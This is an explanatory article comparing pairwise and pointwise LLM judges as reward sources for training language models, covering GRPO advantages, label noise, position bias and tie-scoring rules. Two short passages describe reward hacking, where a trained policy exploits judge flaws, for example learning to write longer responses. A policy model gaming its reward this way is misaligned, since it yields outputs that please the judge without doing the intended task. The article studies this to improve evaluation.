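# Pairwise and Pointwise AI Judges for Training Language Models: Accuracy, Reasoning and Resistance to Gaming

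## What are pairwise and pointwise judges, and why are they used in training?

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates the responses of other language models. Developers use these judges to compare finished systems and to train new ones. In training, the judge's verdict on a response becomes a reward, and the model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce responses that receive higher rewards. A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, while a pointwise judge scores a single response.

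Some tasks need no judge because a short program can check the policy's work, by comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running tests on its code. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, has worked very well on such tasks. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these checkers need a reference answer or an exact specification, and many domains have neither. A short program cannot check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, or whether a summary kept the right things.

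People can judge responses, but not as fast as training requires. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges of both formats and then trained policies against them. They had about 117,000 prompts for the policies and sampled eight responses each time a prompt came up, so a single pass through the prompts requires more than 900,000 graded responses. The older solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a limited sample of responses, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and that model then grades the rest. A general language model with written instructions can replace people in the comparisons too. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the shift to LLM judges to the cost of collecting human preferences.

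### The training loop

In one round of training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Each response is called a rollout. The judge reads the rollouts, singly or two at a time, and the training program turns its verdicts into one number per rollout, the reward. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the word choices in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less probable. In practice, each round uses a large batch of prompts. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, which took around 120 hours on their hardware. Their judges stayed fixed throughout, so the policy had a very large number of attempts to earn high rewards from the same judge.

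### One prompt, judged both ways

Suppose a user gives a model the prompt "Write a two-sentence note telling my neighbour Marta that I have her parcel." Response A reads, "Hi Marta, the courier left your parcel with me at number 12. I'm home after six, so knock whenever suits you." Response B reads, "Your parcel is here. Come and get it."

The pointwise judges of Liu and colleagues score each response with a whole number from 0 to 9. A judge might receive the prompt and response A and return 8. In a separate call, with no memory of the first, it might receive the prompt and response B and return 5. A pairwise judge receives the prompt and both responses in one call and returns its choice, in this case "A".

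The two scores place both notes above the middle of the scale, with a clear gap between them. The pairwise verdict leaves out this information, since it would be "A" whether B were almost as good or complete gibberish. However, the pairwise judge can compare the notes directly and detect that only A gives an address and a time. The pointwise judge has to apply the same standard for an 8 in every call, without another response for comparison.

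Judges also differ in their instructions. The pointwise prompt in Liu and colleagues' study has rules about following the user's request precisely and about helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Lambert reprints a well-known pairwise prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge is instructed to give a short explanation and then a verdict, which may be a tie, and to ignore the length and order of the responses. The pairwise judges that Liu and colleagues trained could not declare a tie and had to name response 1 or response 2.

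### Getting a finer score out of a pointwise judge

Ten possible scores are few when a judge has to separate eight rollouts from the same policy, many of them about equally good. A language model holds more information than the digit it prints, however. Before it produces the next piece of text (a token), it assigns a probability to every token it could produce, including each of the digits 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the ten digits so that they add up to one, and use the expected score as the reward:

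s = Σ x · p(x)

Here x runs over the possible scores and p(x) is the judge's probability for that score. Suppose the judge gives one note a probability of 0.2 for a 7, 0.5 for an 8 and 0.3 for a 9. The expected score is 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1. For another note the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 7.7. The most likely score is 8 for both notes, so the printed scores would probably tie, but the expected scores rank the first note higher.

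If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the digit probabilities depend on what it wrote, so a second run with different reasoning can give the same response a different score. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats a reasoning judge's score as a random draw and samples it several times while training the judge.

### From rewards to updates

The algorithm that Liu and colleagues used to update their policies is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains an additional large model to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces whatever does better than the prediction. GRPO needs no such model. It takes the average reward of the rollouts for the same prompt as the expectation, and computes for each rollout an advantage:

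advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. All the tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so even a good sentence becomes less probable if it appears in a poor response.

Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 8.1, 7.7, 6.5 and 5.7. Their mean is 7.0, and their standard deviation is 0.95 when the sum of squared deviations is divided by four. The advantages are then 1.15, 0.73, −0.52 and −1.36. Some implementations divide by three instead, which gives 1.00, 0.64, −0.45 and −1.18. The signs and ranking stay the same, but the advantages are closer to zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, lists the choice of divisor among the factors that affect the quality of the estimate.

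Advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards within a group. They would stay the same if a harsher judge took three points off every rollout, or if all the gaps were half as wide. The rollout that scored 7.7 has a positive advantage in this group, but it would have a negative one in a group where the others scored 9. A pointwise judge can therefore be too lenient or too strict across the board without doing harm, as long as it gets the order and the relative gaps right among responses to the same prompt.

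Near-ties are more troublesome because, as Lambert notes, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups whose rewards hardly vary. With rewards of 8.11, 8.10, 8.10 and 8.09, the best rollout gets an advantage of 1.41 and the worst gets −1.41. Both are larger in size than any advantage in the group above, where the rewards spanned 2.4 points. If that hundredth of a point is noise in the judge, it still affects the policy as much as a real difference would. When all the rewards are equal, there is nothing to learn, and *OR Else* sets a small minimum for the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

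A pointwise judge reports the absolute level of quality, which a pairwise judge does not, but GRPO discards that information. With either format, the policy learns from how a rollout compares with the rest of its group. A pointwise judge scores each rollout without seeing the others, while a pairwise judge compares rollouts directly, and each rollout's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

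### Three separate choices

"Pairwise" can describe either the data a judge was trained on or how it judges after training, and writers do not always say which they mean. The training data and the judging method are both independent of whether the judge reasons before giving its verdict.

The clearest mixed case is the most common kind of reward model, which rests on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B depends on the gap between the two scores:

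P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point above B, the probability that A is preferred is 0.73, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Here too, only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

To build such a model, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a number instead of text. They then train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The model scores each response separately, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to people's choice. The penalty is 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training lowers the average penalty by raising the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The trained model scores one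 response at a time, so it is a pointwise judge trained on pairwise data.

It also gives no reasons. Song and colleagues wanted a judge that writes a critique before it scores. They wanted to train it on pairs too, since collecting people's absolute scores for single responses costs more than collecting their preferences between two. Their judge writes several critiques and scores for the preferred response and several more for the rejected one, without ever being shown both responses together. Training rewards each score for the preferred response according to how well it beats the rejected response's scores, and each score for the rejected response for staying below the preferred response's scores. After discarding weak preferences and very long examples, they trained on about 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences.

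Liu and colleagues' judges are simpler in this respect, because each type was trained on data in its own format. A much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, supplied scores to train the pointwise judges and choices between two responses to train the pairwise ones. It was the gold-standard judge, meaning that the researchers treated its verdicts as the truth.

| Judge | Training data | What it sees when judging | Reasons first? |
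|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | Pairs | One response | No |
| Song and colleagues | Pairs | One response | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, pointwise | Single scores, 0 to 9 | One response | Versions with and without |
| Liu and colleagues, pairwise | Pairs | Two responses | Versions with and without |

Confusing these choices leads to wrong conclusions. If a pairwise judge that reasons beats a Bradley–Terry model on some test, the cause may be that it sees both responses, that it reasons, or that its underlying model is better. A fair test of the format changes only the format. Reasoning also adds computation during training, since the judge has to generate a written explanation for every verdict. Liu and colleagues set aside four machines with eight graphics processors each to run their reasoning judges, as many as they used to train the policy.

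### When the policy learns the judge

A judge approximates what its designers want, and it makes mistakes. The reward-model survey by Liu and colleagues defines reward hacking as a model finding flaws in the reward and exploiting shortcuts that raise it without completing the intended task. When the reward comes from a judge, the policy learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, because the update rule treats undeserved high scores the same as deserved ones.

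A judge that does well on a fixed set of test responses can still be a bad source of reward, because the policy will later write responses unlike any in the test. The choice between pairwise and pointwise judges therefore depends on how well each kind agrees with reference labels (verdicts from people, a checkable answer or a stronger model), how much fine-tuning and written-out reasoning change that agreement, and what happens to each kind of judge when a policy is trained hard to maximize the reward it gives.

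## How is a judge's accuracy measured, and can the two formats be compared fairly?

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by how often it agrees with reference labels. The result depends on who or what supplied the labels and on how researchers count cases the judge cannot decide. Pairwise and pointwise judges are undecided in different ways, so the counting rule alone can change which format appears more accurate.

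### Where the reference labels come from

Developers want the policy's responses to satisfy people, so people are the obvious source of labels, but they often disagree. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 66% and 63% for two widely used datasets. They also asked 20 graduate students to compare pairs of answers, with different students seeing each pair in opposite orders. The students contradicted each other on 14.5% of pairs when six models of very different ability had written the answers, and on 33.2% when a single model had written them. A judge that agrees with one person's labels 70% of the time may therefore be about as reliable as another person.

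On hard questions, crowd labels can also be wrong in a predictable direction. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that annotators tend to favour answers that seem plausible or are simply longer. They instead labelled answers by whether they were verifiably correct. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam, logic, mathematics and programming questions several times each, graded the answers automatically, and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. A second model helped remove answers that had failed only because of their formatting. The result was 350 pairs in which the same model wrote both answers in much the same style, but only one was correct.

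A judge that does well on these pairs can find errors but may still be poor at recognising tact or good prose. Such labels also exist only for tasks where a program could have supplied the reward, so anyone who uses them to choose a judge for condolence letters has to assume that skill on those tasks carries over to judging letters.

Liu and colleagues used a stronger model to train and test their judges because it can label any number of responses on any subject, with either scores or choices. A judge's agreement with those labels shows how closely it imitates the stronger model. If the stronger model overrates confident prose, a judge that does the same will get a higher accuracy than one that doesn't.

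### What noisy labels do to a score

Consistent labels on a matter of taste take a lot of work to collect. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to a question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues outside the discussion pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, the figure was 68%, counting only preferences that the researcher held with strong confidence.

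Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time.

Among the 19 models tested, agreement with the labels ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so most of the models may have done no better than chance, and their ranking means little.

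The human figure is also uncertain. For many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal, sometimes from two different people, and treated the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Each researcher had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for fifteen proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and had the same doubt about the models, which wrote little and could not search the web.

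A rough calculation shows how far noise of this size lowers a judge's score. Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better, and that the label and the outside researcher each pick it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

Solving gives q ≈ 0.87. A flawless judge would score 87%, because it would be marked wrong wherever the label was wrong. Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%, so label noise explains only a small part of its shortfall.

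Filtering the pairs makes the labels more reliable but the test less like training. Baig and colleagues dropped pairs with similar scores, and Tan and colleagues kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Neither test contains many pairs of responses nearly equal in quality, which are common among rollouts from one policy.

### Accuracy, flips and ties

A pairwise judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the response that the label favours. Guessing gives 50%. A judge may also have position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first or whichever comes second. To check for this, researchers run each pair a second time with the order swapped. The verdict has flipped if the judge picks a different response the second time.

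If the two responses are swapped, a judge that always picks the first one changes its verdict on every pair, and a judge that guesses changes it on about half. Feng and colleagues tested judges on 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. These figures include pairs where the judge declared a tie in only one of the two orders.

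A model's position bias can reverse from one task to another. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. On the pairs where GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it favoured the text shown first 97% of the time for readability and 3% of the time for essays. A correction fitted to one task would have made the model's judgments on the other worse.

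Position-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. Guessing gives 25% on this measure and 50% on ordinary accuracy, so a score of 60% is a much better result on this measure. If the judge cannot declare ties, any pair where its verdict flips when the order is swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other. Accuracy averaged over both orders therefore equals position-consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate.

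When a judge can declare ties, Tan and colleagues count its verdict on a pair as correct if it chooses the right response in one order and declares a tie in the other. They count choosing a different response in each order, or declaring a tie in both, as an error.

### Why an alpha of 0.89 is not an accuracy of 89%

Pointwise judges return scores, so researchers can also ask how close those scores come to reference scores. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

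α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference. The observed part is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the reference score for the same response. The chance part is the average squared difference between any two scores in the pool, whichever responses they belong to. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

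Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each, and two judges who are off by exactly one point every time:

| | Prompt 1, response A | Prompt 1, response B | Prompt 2, response C | Prompt 2, response D | Alpha | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Judge 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0 of 2 |
| Judge 2 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 of 2 |

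The observed disagreement is 1 for both judges. The disagreement expected by chance is between 21 and 22, because the responses to prompt 1 are much better than those to prompt 2. Both judges therefore have an alpha of 0.95, although judge 1 puts every pair in the wrong order. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so judge 1 would train the policy to prefer the worse response to both prompts, while judge 2 would do no harm.

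Suppose a pointwise judge has an alpha of 0.89 and a pairwise judge has an accuracy of 90%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because chance is 0 for alpha and 50% for accuracy. Rescaling the accuracy so that chance is 0 gives 0.80, but the two figures still measure different things. Alpha rises when the test mixes very good and very bad responses from different prompts, while accuracy rises when the two responses in each pair differ greatly in quality. Calculating one figure from the other requires the underlying verdicts.

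### Turning scores into choices

A fair comparison tests both judges on the same pairs and grades them against the same labels. The pointwise judge's choice is the response it scores higher. Baig and colleagues tested Fable 5 this way and found 58% accuracy when it scored proposals separately and 60% when it saw both together, a difference of about two of the 92 pairs.

The remaining difficulty is how to score ties and flips. For example, on 100 pairs where the label always names a winner, a pointwise judge might give equal scores on 10 pairs, choose correctly on 75 and choose wrongly on 15. A pairwise judge might flip on 20 of the same pairs, choose correctly in both orders on 72 and choose wrongly in both on 8.

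| Judge | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Accuracy if undecided pairs are errors | Accuracy if they are half-correct | Accuracy if they are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 75 | 15 | 10 ties | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| Pairwise | 72 | 8 | 20 flips | 72% | 82% | 90% |

The pointwise judge leads by three points under the strict rule but trails by two if undecided pairs count as half-correct. The pairwise judge has ten more undecided pairs, so half credit raises its score by five points more than the pointwise judge's, which reverses any pointwise lead of less than five points under the strict rule.

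Half credit gives the same accuracy, on average, as breaking each tie with a coin flip or showing each pair once in a random order, so it better reflects a training run that judges each pair only once. The strict rule better reflects a run that judges each pair in both orders and discards any verdict that flips. Leaving out undecided pairs is the least fair of the three, because a judge can raise its accuracy by declining to decide the hard ones.

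Published comparisons sometimes mix rules for scoring ties. *TASTE* gives a model half credit when it assigns exactly even odds to both proposals, but excludes seven ties among the human scores from its estimate of human accuracy. Giving those seven ties half credit would lower the human estimate from 77% to about 75%.

Developers can resolve most undecided pairs by using the judge's probabilities. For a pointwise judge, the expected score described earlier separates many responses that have the same printed score. For a pairwise judge, *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up each outcome's probability over the two orders. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the verdict flips between the two orders, but A wins on total probability, with 1.3 against 0.7 for B.

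Wang and colleagues recorded flips as ties and counted ties as errors. Using the summed probabilities raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.7% to 81.5% and Llama 3.2 3B's from 72.1% to 78.9%, with no change to either model. If a study uses summed probabilities for one format but only printed verdicts for the other, its comparison partly reflects the different ways of breaking ties.

### Contradictory scores and circular preferences

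Contradictions between a judge's verdicts reveal some of its errors without any labels. Wang and colleagues defined two kinds of contradiction and measured both in four models from 2024.

Score-comparison inconsistency occurs when a model's scores for two responses do not match its direct comparison of them. For example, the model may prefer the response it scored lower, or choose a winner between two responses it scored equally. Pairwise transitivity inconsistency occurs when a model's comparisons among three responses conflict. The model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or it may judge A tied with B and B tied with C but prefer A to C.

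| Judge | Scores contradict comparison, 1–5 scale | The same, with expected scores | Sets of four responses with a transitivity violation | Sets of five with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 24.3% |

Scores and comparisons conflict partly because a scale with only five possible scores produces many ties. Conflicts became less common when Wang and colleagues used expected scores on a finer scale, but the same model still gave contradictory verdicts in the two formats on at least one pair in seven.

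The transitivity figures look worse than they are, because a set counts as a violation if any three of its members fail the test, and a set of five contains ten triples. If violations were independent, a rate of about 3% per triple would give results close to both of GPT-4o's figures. Most violations involve ties, and the ties include flips. Brocai and Becker found no full circles in their samples from six newer models, while tie-related violations affected between 4% and 29% of triples.

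A judge can produce tie-related violations without being irrational. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, a judge may be unable to tell A from B or B from C but still detect the difference between A and C. When Wang and colleagues broke the ties by summing probabilities, GPT-4o's violation rate for sets of four fell from 11.7% to 2.8%.

Full circles have an older measure, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply to language models. Suppose a judge compares every pair among n responses without ties, and response i wins sᵢ comparisons. In a triple without a circle, exactly one response beats both of the others. Counting the pairs of responses that each response has beaten therefore gives the number of triples without a circle, and the rest are circular:

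circular triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of circular triples divided by the largest number possible. Eight responses form 56 triples, of which at most 20 can be circular. If the responses win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, no triple is circular and the coefficient is 1. If four responses win 4 comparisons each and four win 3 each, 20 triples are circular and the coefficient is 0.

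A judge with a high coefficient can still be inaccurate or unstable. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that invents a random order on each run and reports comparisons that fit it. Its preferences never form a circle within a run, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. On real cases of housing allocation and emergency triage, the Llama model they tested produced the fewest circles, while the Qwen model gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next. Pointwise scores cannot form a circle within a run because numbers always have an order, so the absence of circles is no evidence that a pointwise judge is good.

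### Do errors on near-equal pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker argue that overall flip and circularity rates are weak evidence of how well a judge ranks responses, because these rates mostly reflect pairs that are nearly equal. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the log-probabilities of the two verdicts differ by the gap in quality between the responses. With a gap of 0, both verdicts have a probability of 0.5, so a flip is no evidence against the judge. With a gap of 3, the better response should win 95% of the time, so a verdict for the other is probably a real mistake.

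The first test was a simulation in which every judge agreed with the human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs, and the judges differed only in where their errors fell. Judges that made more of their errors on far-apart pairs produced clearly worse rankings.

The results with real models were similar. When Gemma 3 4B compared texts for readability, it kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the two texts swapped places, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings had nearly the same correlation with the human ranking, 0.68 and 0.69. Across the twelve combinations of model and text collection, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest quarter. The correlation with consistency on all pairs was 0.56, which is not statistically significant with twelve data points.

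Feng and colleagues found a much closer link between consistency and quality. Across thirteen models, the rate of inconsistent verdicts correlated at 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with reference labels. The two results are compatible, because Feng and colleagues counted individual errors while Brocai and Becker compared whole rankings, in which errors on close pairs can cancel out. Which result is more relevant to training depends on whether judging a group of rollouts is more like making individual verdicts or producing a whole ranking.

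A collection of 200 student essays contains many pairs that are far apart in quality, and these pairs largely determine the ranking. A group of rollouts from one policy may contain very few such pairs. Feng and colleagues built their single-model test to imitate this situation, using six answers to each question from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges were far less consistent on it than on the easier test, which used answers from six different models.

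| Judge | Inconsistent after a swap, six different models | Inconsistent after a swap, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |

Scores and direct comparisons also agreed less often on harder pairs. For GPT-5-Chat, agreement fell from 78% on the easier pairs to 42% on the harder ones, though ties between similar answers may account for much of the drop. Feng and colleagues found that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. Inconsistent verdicts fell by 16% when a judge wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, once per question and used it for every pair.

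A single error on a close pair still does little harm in training, since it only favours one response over another that is about as good. If the errors are random, they favour no particular trait and should largely cancel out over thousands of prompts. But they add noise, which GRPO amplifies just as it amplifies tiny gaps between scores. In the group of eight where every rollout wins three or four comparisons, the results barely rank the rollouts, yet four get an advantage of 1 and the other four get −1, while even the best rollout in a perfectly ordered group gets only 1.53.

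Errors that always favour the same trait are more dangerous. Brocai and Becker describe one judge that is right when two responses differ widely in quality but picks the longer one when they are close, and another that is better on close pairs than on widely separated ones. They consider the first much better, which is true for ranking a varied set of texts. In training, however, most pairs may be close in quality. The first judge would then reward length across many groups of responses, and the policy would learn to write longer ones. Flip rates would not reveal the problem, because a judge that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict in both orders.

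## Which format agrees better with reference labels?

Neither format agrees better with reference labels in every setting. Models not specially trained as judges usually match people's choices between ordinary chat responses more often when they judge pairwise, though ties inflate the pairwise lead. Pointwise judges have done better on pairs in which the worse response looks more impressive, but only weak models gained much from judging pointwise. When researchers trained judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B) on the same pairs in both formats, the two formats were almost equally accurate once ties and flips were treated the same way.

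### Ordinary pairs and misleading pairs

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the formats on an ordinary set of pairs and a misleading one, using models that are now old. The ordinary set, from MT-Bench, had 1,131 human verdicts on pairs of chat responses. The misleading set, LLMBar-Adversarial, had 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. In one pair, the instruction asks for an example of artificial intelligence. The better response describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other lists applications from self-driving cars to fraud detection, which seems more thorough but ignores the request for a single example.

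The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdicts.

| Judge | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise | LLMBar, pointwise | LLMBar, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 61.4% | 48.6% |

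Every judge with results on both sets did better pairwise on MT-Bench and better pointwise on LLMBar. GPT-3.5's pairwise accuracy on LLMBar was 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the impressive-looking responses must have misled it. Scoring the responses separately raised its accuracy only to about chance, so it could not identify the better response in either format.

The pointwise lead on LLMBar shrinks as the judges get better, from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 10 for GPT-4o-mini, 5 for GPT-4 and 2 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o lead is a difference of six pairs out of 319.

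The Llama result is doubtful. A second table in the same paper gives Llama's pairwise accuracy as 61.4%, and that table's breakdown by type of pair adds up to the same figure. If that figure is right, Llama did equally well in both formats, since its pointwise accuracy was also 61.4%.

Ties probably explain part of the MT-Bench gap. On MT-Bench, where the pointwise judges did worse than the pairwise ones, Jeong and colleagues used the judges' printed whole-number scores, and people could also declare ties. The pointwise judges did better on LLMBar, where the paper used expected scores, which are finer and rarely tie. More frequent ties by GPT-4o would also explain why its pointwise accuracy on MT-Bench was nine points below GPT-4o-mini's, although it was ahead in the other three columns.

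A further test used 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark whose labels have no ties, with expected scores for the pointwise judges. GPT-4o's pairwise lead was only 3.6 points (93.9% against 90.2%), compared with 17 on MT-Bench. But the RewardBench pairs are much easier, which leaves less room for a gap. GPT-4o made only 22 errors pairwise and 35 pointwise. The other three judges also did better pairwise, by 4 to 12 points, so ties cannot fully explain the pairwise advantage.

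### Correct reasons, wrong verdicts

To find out why pairwise judges chose the misleading responses, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 describe the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing. They then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on LLMBar. In 64 of them, GPT-3.5 had correctly described what was wrong with the response it then chose.

They suggest that comparing two responses directly draws the judge towards features that are easy to compare, much as an interviewer might choose the more fluent of two candidates over the better engineer. The 64 cases fit this explanation, since the judge had found the flaw but given it too little weight. But these cases don't establish it, because a pointwise judge might also notice a flaw and still give the response a high score. Testing the explanation would require counting such cases for pointwise judges too.

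PREPAIR, a proposed remedy, combines pairwise and pointwise judging. The judge first analyses each response in a separate call, without seeing the other. In a final call, it sees both responses with both analyses and chooses between them. Across six models, this raised average accuracy on LLMBar from 59.5% to 70.6%.

A control experiment shows that analyzing each response separately matters. In the control, the judge wrote the same two analyses in the same layout, but with both responses in view. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose only from 36.1% to 37.6% in the control, compared with 54.2% with separate analyses. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 68.7% in the control and to 78.1% with separate analyses.

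Stronger judges improved less. GPT-4 gained three points, and GPT-4o judged only one more pair correctly. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR lowered accuracy by about three points each for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 and made little difference for the other two models. It still beat pointwise scoring there for all four, so it kept much of the benefit of direct comparison.

PREPAIR needs extra calls, but the analyses are reusable. In a group of eight rollouts, eight analyses would serve all 28 possible comparisons.

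### Both formats trained on the same pairs

Prompted models may judge better in one format because they have had more training on it. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by training judges in both formats on the same 22,000 pairs, starting from the same Llama models.

Whitehouse and colleagues built their training pairs without human labels. About 17,000 prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each of these, a model produced the worse response by altering the prompt and answering the altered version. The other 5,000 prompts were mathematics problems, for which the worse response was one that reached a wrong answer. Because the better response in every pair was known, they could train the judges with GRPO as if judging were a task with checkable answers.

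The pairwise judge wrote its reasoning and named a winner. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Training included every pair in both orders, and in one version the judge received the reward only if it was correct in both orders.

The pointwise judge scores the two responses in separate calls, so it never sees them together. In each call, it reads one response, writes its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 10 with up to one decimal place. The training program then compares the scores. It gives the judge a reward of 1 if the better response scored higher, such as 7.4 against 6.9, and nothing if it scored lower. Over thousands of pairs, the judge learns which qualities should raise or lower a score.

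This reward depends only on the order of two scores, unlike the reward in Song and colleagues' method. A judge that scored everything between 2 and 4 would get the same reward as one that used the whole scale, if both ordered the responses the same way. The trained judge's scores are therefore unreliable as absolute marks, but this matters little under GRPO.

Whitehouse and colleagues tested the judges on two sets of pairs with checkable answers and reported accuracy under the strict rule. The first set, PPE Correctness, has about 12,700 pairs from tests of mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and instruction-following. The second consists of the 350 JudgeBench pairs described earlier.

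The table adds accuracy with half credit, which for the pairwise judges is their average over the two orders.

| Judge | PPE, strict | PPE, flips or ties | PPE, half credit | JudgeBench, strict | JudgeBench, flips or ties | JudgeBench, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training, pairwise | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% | 32.3% | 37.4% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training, pointwise | 42.9% | 25.1% | 55.5% | 46.3% | 26.9% | 59.8% |
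| J1 8B, pairwise | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% | 57.3% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, reward only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% | 45.4% | 26.0% | 58.5% |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% | 57.7% | 8.0% | 61.7% |
| J1 70B, pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% | 60.0% | 20.6% | 70.8% |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 16.6% | 68.3% |

Under the strict rule, the 8B pointwise judge beats the best pairwise one on PPE Correctness, 53.8% to 43.9%. Nearly all of this lead arises because the pairwise judge flips on many more pairs than the pointwise judge ties on. With half credit for flips and ties, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, and the two pairwise versions score 58.3% and 58.8%. At 70B, the pointwise judge leads by four points under the strict rule, but the pairwise judge leads by 0.7 points with half credit.

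The results differ on JudgeBench, where the 8B pointwise judge still leads by about three points with half credit. At 70B, the strict scores are identical, and the pairwise judge leads by two and a half points with half credit. With only 350 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so neither lead is reliable.

Rewarding the 8B pairwise judge only when it was right in both orders raised its strict accuracy on PPE from 39.1% to 43.9%, but its accuracy in a single order did not improve. The judge became more consistent but no better at telling which response was right, so a training run that shows it each pair in only one order would gain little from this change.

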